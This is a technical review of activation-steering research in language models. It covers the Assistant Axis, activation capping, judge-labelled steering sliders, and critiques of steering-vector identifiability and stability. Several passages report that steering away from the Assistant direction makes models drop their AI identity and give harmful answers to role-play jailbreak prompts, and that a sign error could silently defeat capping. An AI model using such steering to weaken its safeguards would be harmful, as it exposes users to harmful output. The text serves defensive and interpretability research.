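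| Model | Roles, negative end | Roles, positive end | Traits, negative end | Traits, positive end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Bohemian, trickster, bard | Engineer, analyst, researcher | Methodical, calm | Edgy, whimsical |
| Qwen 3 32B | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer | Calm, solemn | Mercurial, edgy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ghost, hermit, wraith | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator | Diplomatic, supportive | Flippant, impulsive |

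Lu and colleagues found that the first role component was nearly the same in all three models. They measured how closely each role aligned with it, and the correlation between any two models was above 0.92. Later components were less similar across models. For the third, the correlation was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was almost unrelated to either.

The researchers then projected the average activation from the models' default responses onto each component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default was within 0.03 of one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from both ends of each of the next nine. This singles out the first component as the one related to the Assistant and shows which end is the Assistant's. The end has to be identified because, as the table shows, the Assistant-like end came out positive for roles and negative for traits.

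### Why Lu and colleagues define the axis by a contrast

Lu and colleagues first found the axis with PCA, then defined their Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average of the fully role-played vectors. The order of subtraction therefore sets its sign. Its cosine with the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model (an angle of less than about 45 degrees) and above 0.60 at every layer (less than about 53 degrees).

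The two directions can differ because the first component describes how the roles differ from one another, while the contrast describes how the default differs from the average role. Suppose there are four role vectors, (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their first component is the first axis. If the default activation is (3, 3), it lies as far along that component as the most extreme role, but the contrast is (3, 3) and has a cosine of only 0.71 with the component. If the default is (0, 3), it lies in the middle of the component and can't orient it, although the contrast still points from the average role to the default.

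Something like the second case occurred in Llama 3.1 70B, where the default was not at either end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the contrast for new models, since the first component may not have the same meaning in each one.

The contrast also has a weakness. It always exists, because any default activation differs from the average role in some way, even if only trivially, in formatting. PCA supplied the evidence that the characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

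### Testing what the axis does

The roles at each end of an axis show what it correlates with, but not how adding it to the activations affects the model. Lu and colleagues tested this by steering in both directions. They prompted the models to act in 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Qwen, playing a debugger, gave its own name when unsteered. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

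Steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful answers to 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts drew harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Steering away from the Assistant made harmful answers slightly more common. So the sign that identifies the Assistant is also the right sign for steering. This was not true of some directions in earlier sections.

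The opposite end of the axis is harder to name. Steering away from the Assistant produced mostly human characters in Qwen, mostly nonhuman ones in Gemma and an even mixture in Llama. Strong steering in this direction often produced mystical prose. Roles far from the Assistant are not necessarily harmful. The angel and demon roles were about equally far away, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

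Even the Assistant end of the axis has a different meaning in a base model, which developers have not yet trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to base models, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. "Assistant" accurately names the direction in a chat model, but "helpful professional" would be closer in a base model.

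### Activation capping on a reversed axis

In simulated conversations, scores on the Assistant Axis stayed fairly high during coding and fell during therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Lu and colleagues designed activation capping to prevent the fall without changing activations that are already in the normal range. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

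h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, rescaled to length one, and τ is a threshold. If the score v·h is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the score is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Despite its name, then, this cap is a lower limit.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of scores from a large set of responses. Suppose five activations have scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the 25th percentile is 2. The table shows each activation's score along the correct axis after capping with that axis and with its negative.

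| Score before capping | Correct axis, τ = 2 | Reversed axis, τ = 2 | Reversed axis, τ recalculated as −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | −2 | 6 |

Reversing the axis while keeping the old threshold pushes every activation far from the Assistant, which users would probably notice at once. The error in the last column is harder to notice. If the analyst also recalculates the 25th percentile with the reversed axis, the cap lowers the most Assistant-like activation and leaves the drifting ones unchanged. The model would behave almost normally, so the analyst might conclude that capping doesn't work.

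With the correct axis, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They chose these layers and the threshold by comparing results on the same kinds of tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

In both models, capping along the first principal component reduced harmful responses less than capping along the contrast did. Unlike the contrast, the first principal component also requires a separate sign check at every layer.

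The published descriptions of capping could lead to a sign error. The formula sets a minimum, but the instructions in the code repository, safety-research's *The Assistant Axis*, describe capping as preventing activations from "exceeding a threshold", which would be a maximum. Both descriptions can be correct if the code's capping vectors point away from the Assistant, because a minimum of τ along v is the same operation as a maximum of −τ along −v.

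A reversed vector would also explain why Lu and colleagues report that the average default response lies near the 25th percentile of the scores, when one would expect it to score higher than most role-played responses. This isn't conclusive, because the data also included responses to prompts about traits, and some of those may have scored higher than the default. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the vector's sign, because the 25th percentile along −v is the 75th percentile along v, a much stricter minimum.

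### Letting a language model name the ends

The Assistant was an obvious reference point for the role vectors, but a writing tool that finds new axes for each user's request has none. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) uses a language model to choose each axis's name and sign.

DimSteer generates 30 responses to the user's prompt with a small Qwen model and averages the layer-21 activations of each response. It then runs PCA on the 30 averages and keeps up to three components, which become sliders beside the draft. For each component, the program takes these steps:

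1. Project the 30 responses onto the component and select three examples from each end.
2. Show the six texts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, marked as the negative and positive ends, and ask for the main difference in style, tone or rhetoric.
3. Record the judge's one- or two-word label, its true-or-false answer on whether the positive end has more of that property, and its score for how coherent the contrast is.
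4. If the answer is false, multiply the component by −1 and swap the examples.

After the last step, moving a slider to the right should increase the named property. For example, a request for an urgent workplace message produced sliders for urgency, formality and directness.

Mallavarapu and Gu asked 16 people to revise drafts with the sliders and with written instructions. They found the sliders less demanding and finished tasks in 3.2 minutes on average, compared with 5.7 minutes using instructions. They split evenly on which they preferred for their own writing.

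Participants rated the labels mildly favourably on a seven-point scale. The median was 5 for whether the labels accurately described the changes. It was 4.5 for whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, which was not reliably above the neutral midpoint of 4. All participants used the same sliders for four of the five tasks, so the ratings cover few distinct axes. The study also included no deliberately mislabelled sliders to show how low a bad label would score. Mallavarapu and Gu list an independent check of labels and signs as future work.

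Their earlier test of the method comes closer to such a check. In *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026), Mallavarapu and Gu showed the judge texts that the model had written while they steered it in each direction along the component. People then compared texts from the two ends with the label and found it mostly or highly accurate in 75.6 per cent of their ratings. In a separate test, 72.8 per cent of the labels matched a control that people had requested before seeing any labels. That test doesn't check the sign, because a slider called "formality" matches a request for formality whichever way it moves the text.

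### How a wrong label can look convincing

DimSteer's judge has to name a difference even when there isn't a meaningful one, and any six texts will differ in many ways by chance. Suppose each text has a one-half chance of having each of 50 unrelated properties. The chance that a particular property appears in all three texts at one end and none at the other is 1 in 32. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 80 per cent. The judge could correctly name that property and give the contrast a high coherence score, although the component has nothing to do with it. DimSteer keeps the coherence score for diagnosis and does not use it to reject sliders.

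The judge's instructions add to the problem because they call for a property of style, tone or rhetoric. The judge may therefore label a component "enthusiasm" even if it mainly separates long responses from short ones. This risk is realistic because the leading components in a DeepSeek model mostly reflected the structure of the responses, and only 35.3 per cent of labels matched what people had requested.

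A judge can also identify the right property but choose the wrong end. If the true component increases formality and the judge answers "false", the program reverses a correct slider. If the judge is biased toward answering "true", the program keeps the solver's arbitrary sign. The label and the answer also have to agree. "Formality" with one sign and "casualness" with the other describe the same slider, so an analyst who edits the label without checking the sign can introduce an error.

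Two checks that need little compute would catch many of these mistakes. The program could repeat the question with the two ends swapped and discard the slider if the judge does not reverse its answer. It could also test whether the named property increases along the component in some of the other 24 responses, since a pattern that appeared in six texts by chance would usually not hold in the rest.

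DimSteer shows its judge only unsteered text, so even a perfect judge could give a slider the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* documents that the sign that identifies a property is not always the one that produces it. Strong steering makes this more of a concern. At the end of a slider, DimSteer adds a vector one and a half times as long as the activation, so the steered activations may be far from those that produced the judge's examples. The earlier version of the method avoids this problem by showing the judge steered text.

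### Three sources of meaning

A third way to orient an axis is to use EasySteer's rule, which flips a component if the positive examples score lower on average than the negative ones. This requires a candidate concept and labelled examples, but the analyst can choose both after PCA has found the axis.

| Source of meaning | What the analyst needs | What decides the sign | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
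| Fixed reference point | An activation that belongs at one end | The reference should score high | The reference lies near the middle |
| Labelled examples | A candidate concept and labels for it | Positive examples should have the higher average | The axis has little to do with the concept |
| Judged examples | Texts from both ends and a judge | The end with more of the named property should score high | The judge names a chance difference or picks the wrong end |

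A fixed reference is the easiest to reproduce because the analyst can recompute the axis without making a new judgement. But it identifies only one end of the axis. The characters at the end opposite the Assistant, for example, vary widely. With labelled examples, the analyst can reject a proposed name, because a concept unrelated to the axis will have similar averages for its positive and negative examples. Only with judged examples can the analyst find a name nobody had considered, but the name and the sign come from the same few texts, so one misreading can make both wrong.

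The methods work well together. Once a judge has called an axis "formality", the analyst can write formal and informal versions of the same prompts and compute the difference in means. A clearly positive cosine with the axis supports both the name and the sign, a clearly negative one suggests a reversed sign, and one near zero suggests a wrong name. DimSteer can already do most of this. When a user types in a property that PCA did not find, the program generates contrasting descriptions and computes a difference in means from them. This takes about 19 seconds, compared with 9 for finding the PCA axes, so checking every slider would cause a noticeable delay.

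None of this replaces a steering test. Lu and colleagues named the later components of their role space by inspecting the roles at each end. They put question marks after some of the names and note that steering experiments would be necessary to understand those components properly. A good test would add the axis with each sign, have judges rate the named property without knowing which sign produced each text, and include random directions of the same length for comparison.

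### Singular vectors of a model's weights

Researchers have also looked for meaning in axes that come from a model's weights and require no example texts. By 2022 they were applying the SVD to the weight matrices of GPT-2. A weight matrix W turns an input activation h into an output, and the SVD splits that output into separate terms:

Wh = d₁u₁(v₁·h) + d₂u₂(v₂·h) + …

Each term measures the input along v and adds a multiple of u to the output. To interpret u, an analyst computes its dot product with each vocabulary token's vector and reads the highest-scoring tokens. The lowest-scoring tokens are the top tokens for −u.

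Both lists matter because v·h is positive for some inputs and negative for others, so the term can write in either direction. In one attention head of GPT-2 medium, a singular vector had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other, so calling it a "fire" direction would describe only half of what it does. More often, the two ends cover different aspects of one subject.

An analyst can call either end of the axis positive, but must flip the output vector u and the input vector v together, as in any SVD. Suppose d = 2, v = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and the input is (3, 0). The output is 2 × 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 6). Flipping only u gives (0, −6), so an analyst who flipped u to put fire at the positive end but forgot to flip v would predict fire for the inputs that produce ice.

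Interpretability researchers still use this approach. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, the two main components of these models, into singular directions and tests them on tasks such as identifying the indirect object of a sentence. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* analyzes the weights of multilayer perceptrons directly, which avoids having to train a sparse autoencoder.

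## A claim that steering vectors cannot be uniquely recovered

A steering test can show that a direction changes a model's behaviour, but other directions may change it in the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026 workshop) that infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given steering vector, so nobody can recover a unique one from the model's outputs. Their argument concerns parts of a vector that don't affect the output, so it would apply even to a difference in means, which has no ambiguity of sign or rotation.

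### Directions with no effect on the output

When steering adds a small shift αv to an activation h, the model's logits o change approximately in proportion to it:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

The Jacobian J is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the activation. Each number in it is the rate at which one logit changes as one entry of the activation changes. The null space of J contains every vector n for which Jn = 0. For any such n,

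J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so v and v + n have the same first-order effect on every logit. Any multiple of n also works, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

Suppose an activation has three entries and the two logits depend only on the first two. Then n = (0, 0, 1) is in the null space. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) both change the logits by (2, 1), although they are about 66 degrees apart.

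This ambiguity does not extend to sign, because J(−v) = −Jv. Venkatesh and Kurapath count v and −v as the same direction only because their definition ignores any non-zero scaling factor.

Vectors that are equivalent for steering can also differ in other uses. Suppose the activation is h = (2, 5) and the output is its first entry. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) raises the output by the same amount. But ablating the first direction leaves (0, 5), with an output of 0, while ablating the second leaves (−1.5, 1.5), with an output of −1.5. Projection scores along the two directions differ as well. An analyst who has tested a vector only by adding it therefore can't assume it is the right one to ablate or measure along.

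### What the proof needs

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the model is smooth enough to have a Jacobian almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough for different traits to produce different activations, and that J has a rank of at least 1, so that steering can have some effect. None of these assumptions guarantees a null space. A model with 4,096 entries per activation and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has far more logits than entries, so J could have rank 4,096. Only the zero vector would then satisfy Jn = 0.

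The paper's appendix acknowledges that the argument needs at least one null dimension. It suggests that the effective rank of J is low, meaning that most of its singular values are tiny compared with the largest. But a tiny response differs from none, and enough data can reveal it. Under the appendix's own model of noisy logits, the information about the part of v along a unit vector u is

Σ ‖J(xᵢ)u‖² / σ²,

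where the sum runs over prompts xᵢ and σ is the size of the noise. If the response ‖J(xᵢ)u‖ is 0.1 for every prompt and σ is 1, then 10,000 prompts give an information value of 100, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.1. More data are useless only if the response is exactly zero for every prompt.

The Jacobian also varies with the prompt, so a vector n must be in the null space for all prompts at once. Adding prompts can shrink this shared null space but never enlarge it. For example, if one prompt's logits depend only on the first of three entries, the second and third are free. If another prompt's logits depend only on the second entry, just the third remains free, and one more prompt could constrain that entry too.

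In the two models tested, for example, the final normalisation step cancels any change in the length of the last layer's activation. Moving that activation along its own direction therefore has almost no effect on the logits, but that direction differs from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath state the requirement for a shared null space and illustrate it with prompts that all depend on the same 139 dimensions, but they do not test whether this holds for real prompts.

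Outside the linear approximation, the equivalence can fail even when n is exactly null. Suppose the output is x + y² and the activation starts at (0, 0). The Jacobian is (1, 0), so n = (0, 1) has no first-order effect. If v = (1, 0), steering at a strength of 0.1 gives an output of 0.1 for v and 0.11 for v + n. At a strength of 2, the output is 2 for v and 6 for v + n. The proof roughly covers only the low-strength case, and Venkatesh and Kurapath leave the non-linear case to future work.

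Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the researcher can see the activations at one layer, but their definition of equivalence compares only outputs. The difference in means comes directly from those activations, and the same contrast pairs always give the same vector. The theorem therefore limits what can be learned about that vector from its effect on outputs, but doesn't rule out recovering it from the activations.

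### Testing perpendicular vectors instead of null ones

The main experiments add random vectors perpendicular to v, but a perpendicular vector need not be null. If the output depends only on the first entry of the activation and v = (1, 1), then (1, −1) is perpendicular to v, yet adding it to v doubles the effect. The null direction in this example is (0, 1), which isn't perpendicular to v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One set of tests covered formality, politeness and humour. Another covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the differences across 50 contrast pairs to get v.

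In the three-trait tests, they generated ten responses to each of 100 new prompts with v, and ten more with v plus a perpendicular vector v⊥. A program scored each response from 0 to 1, mostly by looking for marker words. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the spread of individual scores. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible and also predicted that the two sets would be highly correlated. The table gives averages over ten random choices of v⊥.

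| Model | Trait | Cohen's d, v against v + v⊥ | Correlation | Effect of v⊥ alone, as a percentage of v's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4 |
| Qwen | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6 |
| Qwen | Humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5 |
| Llama | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8 |
| Llama | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4 |
| Llama | Humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9 |

Every d is below the threshold, but the predicted high correlations did not appear. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the lowest correlations to a ceiling effect, in which scores were already near their maximum.

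The size of v⊥ also matters. It starts as a unit vector, whereas v is a raw average difference whose length the paper does not report. If v had a length of 10, adding a perpendicular unit vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees. The procedure then scales v⊥ so that the combined vector has about the same length as v. Adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, so v⊥ must be small compared with v. If the length increased by 1 per cent, the vector would turn by about 8 degrees. Two vectors that close in direction should steer similarly whether or not J has a null space.

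### Whether the scores detected steering at all

The last column of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. If v⊥ were null, steering with it alone would be the same as not steering, but it scored almost exactly as well as v. Either steering barely changed the scores, or random vectors changed them as much as v did.

Two more controls, an unsteered model and a model steered with −v, would distinguish between these explanations. The table shows the scores each explanation predicts.

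| Explanation | v | v + v⊥ | v⊥ alone | No steering | −v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v works and v⊥ is null | High | High | Unsteered level | Unsteered level | Low |
| The scores don't respond to steering | Unsteered level | Unsteered level | Unsteered level | Unsteered level | Unsteered level |
| Any disturbance raises the score | High | High | High | Unsteered level | High |

The reported results rule out the first row, at least as measured by these scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test −v. They plot unsteered formality scores as the zero point in a test of four steering strengths, but do not report how much steering changed them. In that test, the scores for v and v + v⊥ differed by less than 0.022 for Qwen, which they describe as under 2.5 per cent of the formality score. The score must therefore have been around 0.9 out of 1, leaving little room for steering to raise it. The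 second explanation seems the most likely, although only the missing controls could confirm it.

The differences grew when the prompts varied more. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted and tested vectors in four settings: standard prompts, new topics, new genres, and prompts about refusals and ethical dilemmas. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and setting, d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 and averaged 0.35. Every value exceeded their threshold of 0.2, yet they describe the vectors as "largely observationally equivalent". Six values in the main five-trait results also exceeded the threshold, and effects in one test of changed prompts reached about 0.7. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a d of 0.7 means that a response from the higher-scoring vector outscores one from the other vector about 69 per cent of the time.

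The five-trait tests also compared the difference in means with PCA vectors and found cosines from −0.54 to 0.32. The paper doesn't report how the signs of the PCA vectors were chosen, so only the sizes of these cosines are informative. The largest is 0.54, so the two lines are always at least 57 degrees apart. An angle of 57 degrees is still much closer than chance, because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A difference between the two methods isn't evidence of a null space, because PCA can find a different direction that steers less well, as the tests by Im and Li showed.

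### Why a logit ratio below 1 is expected

A second experiment avoids the text scores by comparing logits directly. This time v⊥ has the same length as v. Venkatesh and Kurapath divide the distance between the logits for v and v + v⊥ by the distance between the logits for v and a random vector r of the same length:

R = ‖o(v) − o(v + v⊥)‖ / ‖o(v) − o(r)‖.

R ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for the five traits. The paper interprets values below 1 as evidence that perpendicular perturbations preserve the output better than random vectors do.

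Geometry alone predicts a ratio below 1. In the linear approximation, the numerator is ‖Jv⊥‖ and the denominator is ‖J(v − r)‖. Suppose J scales every direction equally, so it has no null space, and v, v⊥ and r all have length 1. The ratio is then the length of v⊥, which is 1, divided by the length of v − r, which is about √2 because r is nearly perpendicular to v in a space with thousands of dimensions. This gives about 0.71, which is close to all the five-trait values for Qwen.

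If J responds more strongly to some directions, let a be the size of the logit shift that v causes and b the typical shift from a random vector. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the other, so the two shifts are uncorrelated on average. The ratio becomes approximately

R = b / √(a² + b²).

This is below 1 whenever v has any effect. The reported distances fit the formula, because the distance between the logits for v and for r is roughly the square root of the sum of the two squared shifts. Solving for b/a shows how much the perturbation changed the logits compared with how much v did. The table applies this calculation to the three-trait results.

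| Model | Trait | R | Implied shift from v⊥, relative to v's | Same next token for v and v + v⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Humour | 0.90 | 2.1 | 81% |
| Qwen | Formality | 0.76 | 1.2 | 94% |
| Qwen | Politeness | 0.75 | 1.1 | 93% |
| Llama | Humour | 0.64 | 0.8 | 96% |
| Llama | Formality | 0.49 | 0.6 | 93% |
| Llama | Politeness | 0.65 | 0.9 | 91% |

A null perturbation would have a shift and a ratio of zero. In these tests, the perturbation changed Qwen's logits more than the steering vector did, and for the five traits the two shifts were often nearly equal. The next token usually stayed the same, but this doesn't show that the perturbation was null, because a modest shift in the logits often leaves the most likely token unchanged.

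The lower ratios for Llama suggest that the model is more sensitive to v than to a typical random vector. That is a reasonable property for a steering vector, and it doesn't require a null space.

### Measuring the sensitive directions

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how much of the activation space is null from how activations varied across 200 prompts. They found an effective rank of 139 for Qwen and 57 for Llama. They concede that the covariance of the activations is not the Jacobian, but they use 139 and 57 as the Jacobian's rank in later calculations.

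The directions in which activations vary can be completely different from the directions that affect the output. One entry of the activation might vary widely across prompts without affecting the output, while another stays constant in every prompt but would change the output greatly if altered. The sample covariance of 200 activations also can't have rank above 199, however many directions the model is sensitive to.

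The paper puts the null space at 86 to 94 per cent of the activation space. Those percentages match the result of subtracting the ranks, 139 and 57, from 1,000 and dividing by 1,000. With the models' actual dimensions of 2,048 and 4,096, the same ranks would give 93 and 99 per cent.

The logit test is another reason to doubt these ranks. Suppose Qwen responded equally to 139 directions and not at all to the other 1,909, and v lay entirely within the span of the 139. A random perturbation of the same length would then cause only 26 per cent of the shift that v causes, and R would be about 0.25. The lowest three-trait value of R for Qwen was 0.75. The estimated rank could still be right if v lay mostly in the null directions, but v would then be no better aligned with the sensitive directions than a random vector.

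No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but a separate paper, *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), measures the Jacobian of each layer in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A few directions dominated each Jacobian, and the singular values had similar profiles across samples. This supports the claim that models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. It doesn't establish that the remaining directions have no effect, especially across many layers.

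*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measures sensitivity for a much narrower output, the differences between the logits for the answers A, B and C. The researchers computed the gradient of each difference for many prompts and used SVD to find the directions that the gradients shared. They chose the smallest rank from 2, 4, 8 and 16 that captured 90 per cent of the gradients on validation prompts, or 16 if none did.

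For one prompt, two dimensions would be enough, because three logits have only two independent differences. The procedure gave between 4 and 16 dimensions, depending on the model, so the sensitive directions vary from prompt to prompt. For this output, they still occupy a very small part of the activation space. An analyst who tested steering only on these multiple-choice answers could choose from thousands of directions that have almost no effect on them, many of which might change the model's free-form writing.

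Such measurements can take little compute. *Power Steering* uses power iteration to find the leading directions of the Jacobian between two layers in about 15 forward passes. Researchers could use them to check whether a steering vector lies mainly along sensitive directions, although finding truly null directions would take more work.

### Choosing among equivalent vectors

Only a conditional version of the claim holds. If a vector n has no effect on the outputs a researcher examines, for any of the prompts and strengths tested, those outputs cannot distinguish a steering vector v from v + n. Successful steering therefore does not suffice to show that v is the model's own representation of a concept. The experiments do not show that most of the activation space is null, or that adding a random perpendicular vector has no effect.

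Two other studies give better evidence for the broader point. Vectors from all seven of Braun and colleagues' prompt formats steered in the intended direction on average, even though some were nearly perpendicular to each other. *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in a small Gemma model and compared the vectors with features from a sparse autoencoder. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly perpendicular to the features for the concepts they were meant to represent. However, this mismatch could also arise if the autoencoder didn't find the right features.

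One way to choose a unique vector is to take the shortest one that produces the desired change. *Activation Flow* (2026) does this for a single shift applied to k prompts, with targets for q logits in each, which gives qk equations for a vector with d entries. If d is 4,096 and q is 4, 100 prompts give 400 equations and leave at least 3,696 free directions. With 1,024 prompts, there could be 4,096 independent equations, which would leave no free directions.

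The method moves the activations in small steps, taking the shortest adequate step each time and recomputing the Jacobian as it goes. This removes null components and avoids relying on one linear approximation for a large shift. But the shortest vector is unique by convention, much as an orientation rule makes a sign reproducible. It may not be the direction the model normally uses.

Other researchers prove uniqueness by adding assumptions about the model or the data. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention statistical independence and sparsity as possible assumptions in an abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, but they test neither in their experiments.

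*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) assumes that the model's unembedding vectors, whose dot products with the final representation give the logits, span the whole space. No non-zero vector is then perpendicular to all of them, so the final representation has no null direction. Under this kind of diversity condition, two models with identical output distributions must have representations related by an invertible linear map. The distributions must match exactly, since the paper also constructs models with nearly identical outputs and very different representations.

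*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves that when concept shifts are known only up to an invertible linear map, each learned steering vector may change every concept, because the map can mix concepts. For example, if the true directions for formality and humour are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the learned "formality" vector might be (1, 0.5), which changes both.

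Contrast pairs that differ in exactly one concept avoid this problem. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) shows that such a pair gives a single steering direction for a concept with two values, under the paper's assumptions about how concepts generate text. But real pairs rarely differ in only one concept. For example, Venkatesh and Kurapath's formality prompts contrast a professional email summarising quarterly performance with a text to a friend about how the quarter went, so they also differ in audience and medium.

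*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* replaces the requirement for perfectly matched pairs with a sparsity assumption, which allows several concepts to change at once. The method identifies the separate directions up to order and scale. If the scale can be negative, an analyst still has to determine which way each direction points.

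## Testing whether a direction is stable across samples, seeds and datasets

Proofs that a direction is unique usually assume unlimited data. An analyst with a few hundred prompts also needs to know whether another few hundred would give the same direction. The simplest test is to split the examples in half, compute a direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two directions, called the split-half cosine. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues ran this test on 1,036 concepts in *From Stories to Features* (2026).

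### Stories for 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues gave every concept a named opposite, such as coldness for warmth, because a label like "calm" gives different directions depending on what it is contrasted with. They described each contrast in one or two sentences. Two language models then wrote stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten situations for each combination of model, language and genre. For each situation, the model wrote one story for each side of the contrast, or pole. This gave 1,000 stories per pole for each concept, at a total cost of about $500.

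The researchers ran the stories through Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They averaged each story's activations after the first 50 tokens and took the difference in means between the poles. For the split-half test, they used two halves of 500 stories per pole and kept the two stories about each situation in the same half. They also compared vectors from smaller samples.

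| Stories per pole | How the samples were drawn | Median cosine between vectors | Median AUROC on held-out stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Each pole separately | 0.39–0.47 | 0.81–0.93 |
| 128 | Each pole separately | 0.91–0.93 | 0.985–0.997 |
| 250 | Matched pairs | 0.988–0.990 | not reported |
| 500 | Matched pairs | 0.994–0.995 | not reported |

With eight stories per pole, two vectors for the same concept were typically about 65 degrees apart, yet each separated the poles fairly well. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that a direction is stable.

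### Correcting for the size of the halves

A split-half cosine understates how stable the final direction is, because each half contains only half the data. Suppose the true difference has length 1 and each half adds independent noise with an average squared length of s. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise in one half is nearly perpendicular to the true direction and to the noise in the other half. The dot product of the two half-sample vectors is then about 1, and each has a squared length of about 1 + s. Their cosine is

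c = 1/(1 + s).

Averaging the halves reduces the squared noise to s/2. The cosine between the full-sample direction and the true one is therefore about

1/√(1 + s/2) = √(2c/(1 + c)).

If c is 0.8, the result is about 0.94, or an angle of 19 degrees. Without the square root, the formula gives 0.89, the expected cosine between directions from two independent samples of the full size. Analysts should say which of the two they are reporting.

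The story data fit this model well. Squared noise should be inversely proportional to the number of stories, so a cosine of 0.43 with eight stories predicts 0.92 with 128, which is what the researchers observed. A cosine of 0.989 with 250 matched pairs likewise predicts 0.994 with 500. The matched samples had about a quarter of the squared noise expected from the unmatched ones, probably because much of the plot and setting cancels when both stories share a situation.

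The same relation shows how many examples a model needs. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) extracted difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts from 29 models, using about 250 contrast pairs per concept. Eight models were tested for split-half stability. The cosine between halves was 0.966 to 0.975 in seven of them, but only 0.760 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Henry fits the cosine for n pairs as 1/(1 + k/n), where k measures the noise. The median k was about 49 for Gemma and 3.3 for GPT-2, so Gemma needs about 15 times as many pairs for the same stability. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes 19 × k pairs, or about 930 for a typical Gemma concept.

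Gemma did represent the concepts, since a probe trained on half the pairs classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999. Ablating the estimated direction left a probe's AUROC at about 0.95 in Gemma but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2. Estimation error explains part of this difference. With c at 0.76, a half-sample direction has a cosine of √0.76, or 0.87, with the true one, so ablating it leaves about half the length of the difference in means. Without a split-half test, an analyst might wrongly conclude that Gemma represents these concepts in an unusual way.

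### Distinct directions that still overlap

Similar vectors for two concepts could represent different directions or be noisy estimates of the same one. To distinguish these cases, Scherbakov and colleagues compared the distance between each concept's vector and its nearest neighbour with the vector's estimation noise. They corrected the noise to the full sample size and measured both quantities as sines of angles. They also compared neighbours across different halves of the sample, so that shared sampling noise could not make them look more alike. The distance was more than 2.4 times the noise for every concept in all three models.

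In the Qwen model, for example, the vectors for warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.943, or a sine of 0.33. If the warmth vector has the median split-half cosine, warmth vectors from two full-size samples would differ by a sine of 0.07 to 0.08. In that case, the difference between warmth and empathy is four to five times the sampling noise, so they are two distinct directions.

The warmth and empathy vectors are still poor tools for separating the two concepts. Adding one unit of the warmth vector moves an activation 0.94 units along the empathy vector and only 0.33 units at right angles to it, so empathetic text will also tend to score highly for warmth. The warmth vector overlaps almost as much with the vectors for emotional availability (0.887) and care (0.850). More stories would make each estimate more precise but would not remove the overlap. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore treat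 a high score as evidence, not proof, that a particular concept is active.

An analyst could subtract the part of the warmth vector that lies along the empathy vector, but the remainder would be only a third as long and just as noisy. If both vectors have typical, independent noise, the remainder would be about 12 degrees from its true direction, compared with 3 degrees for the original warmth vector.

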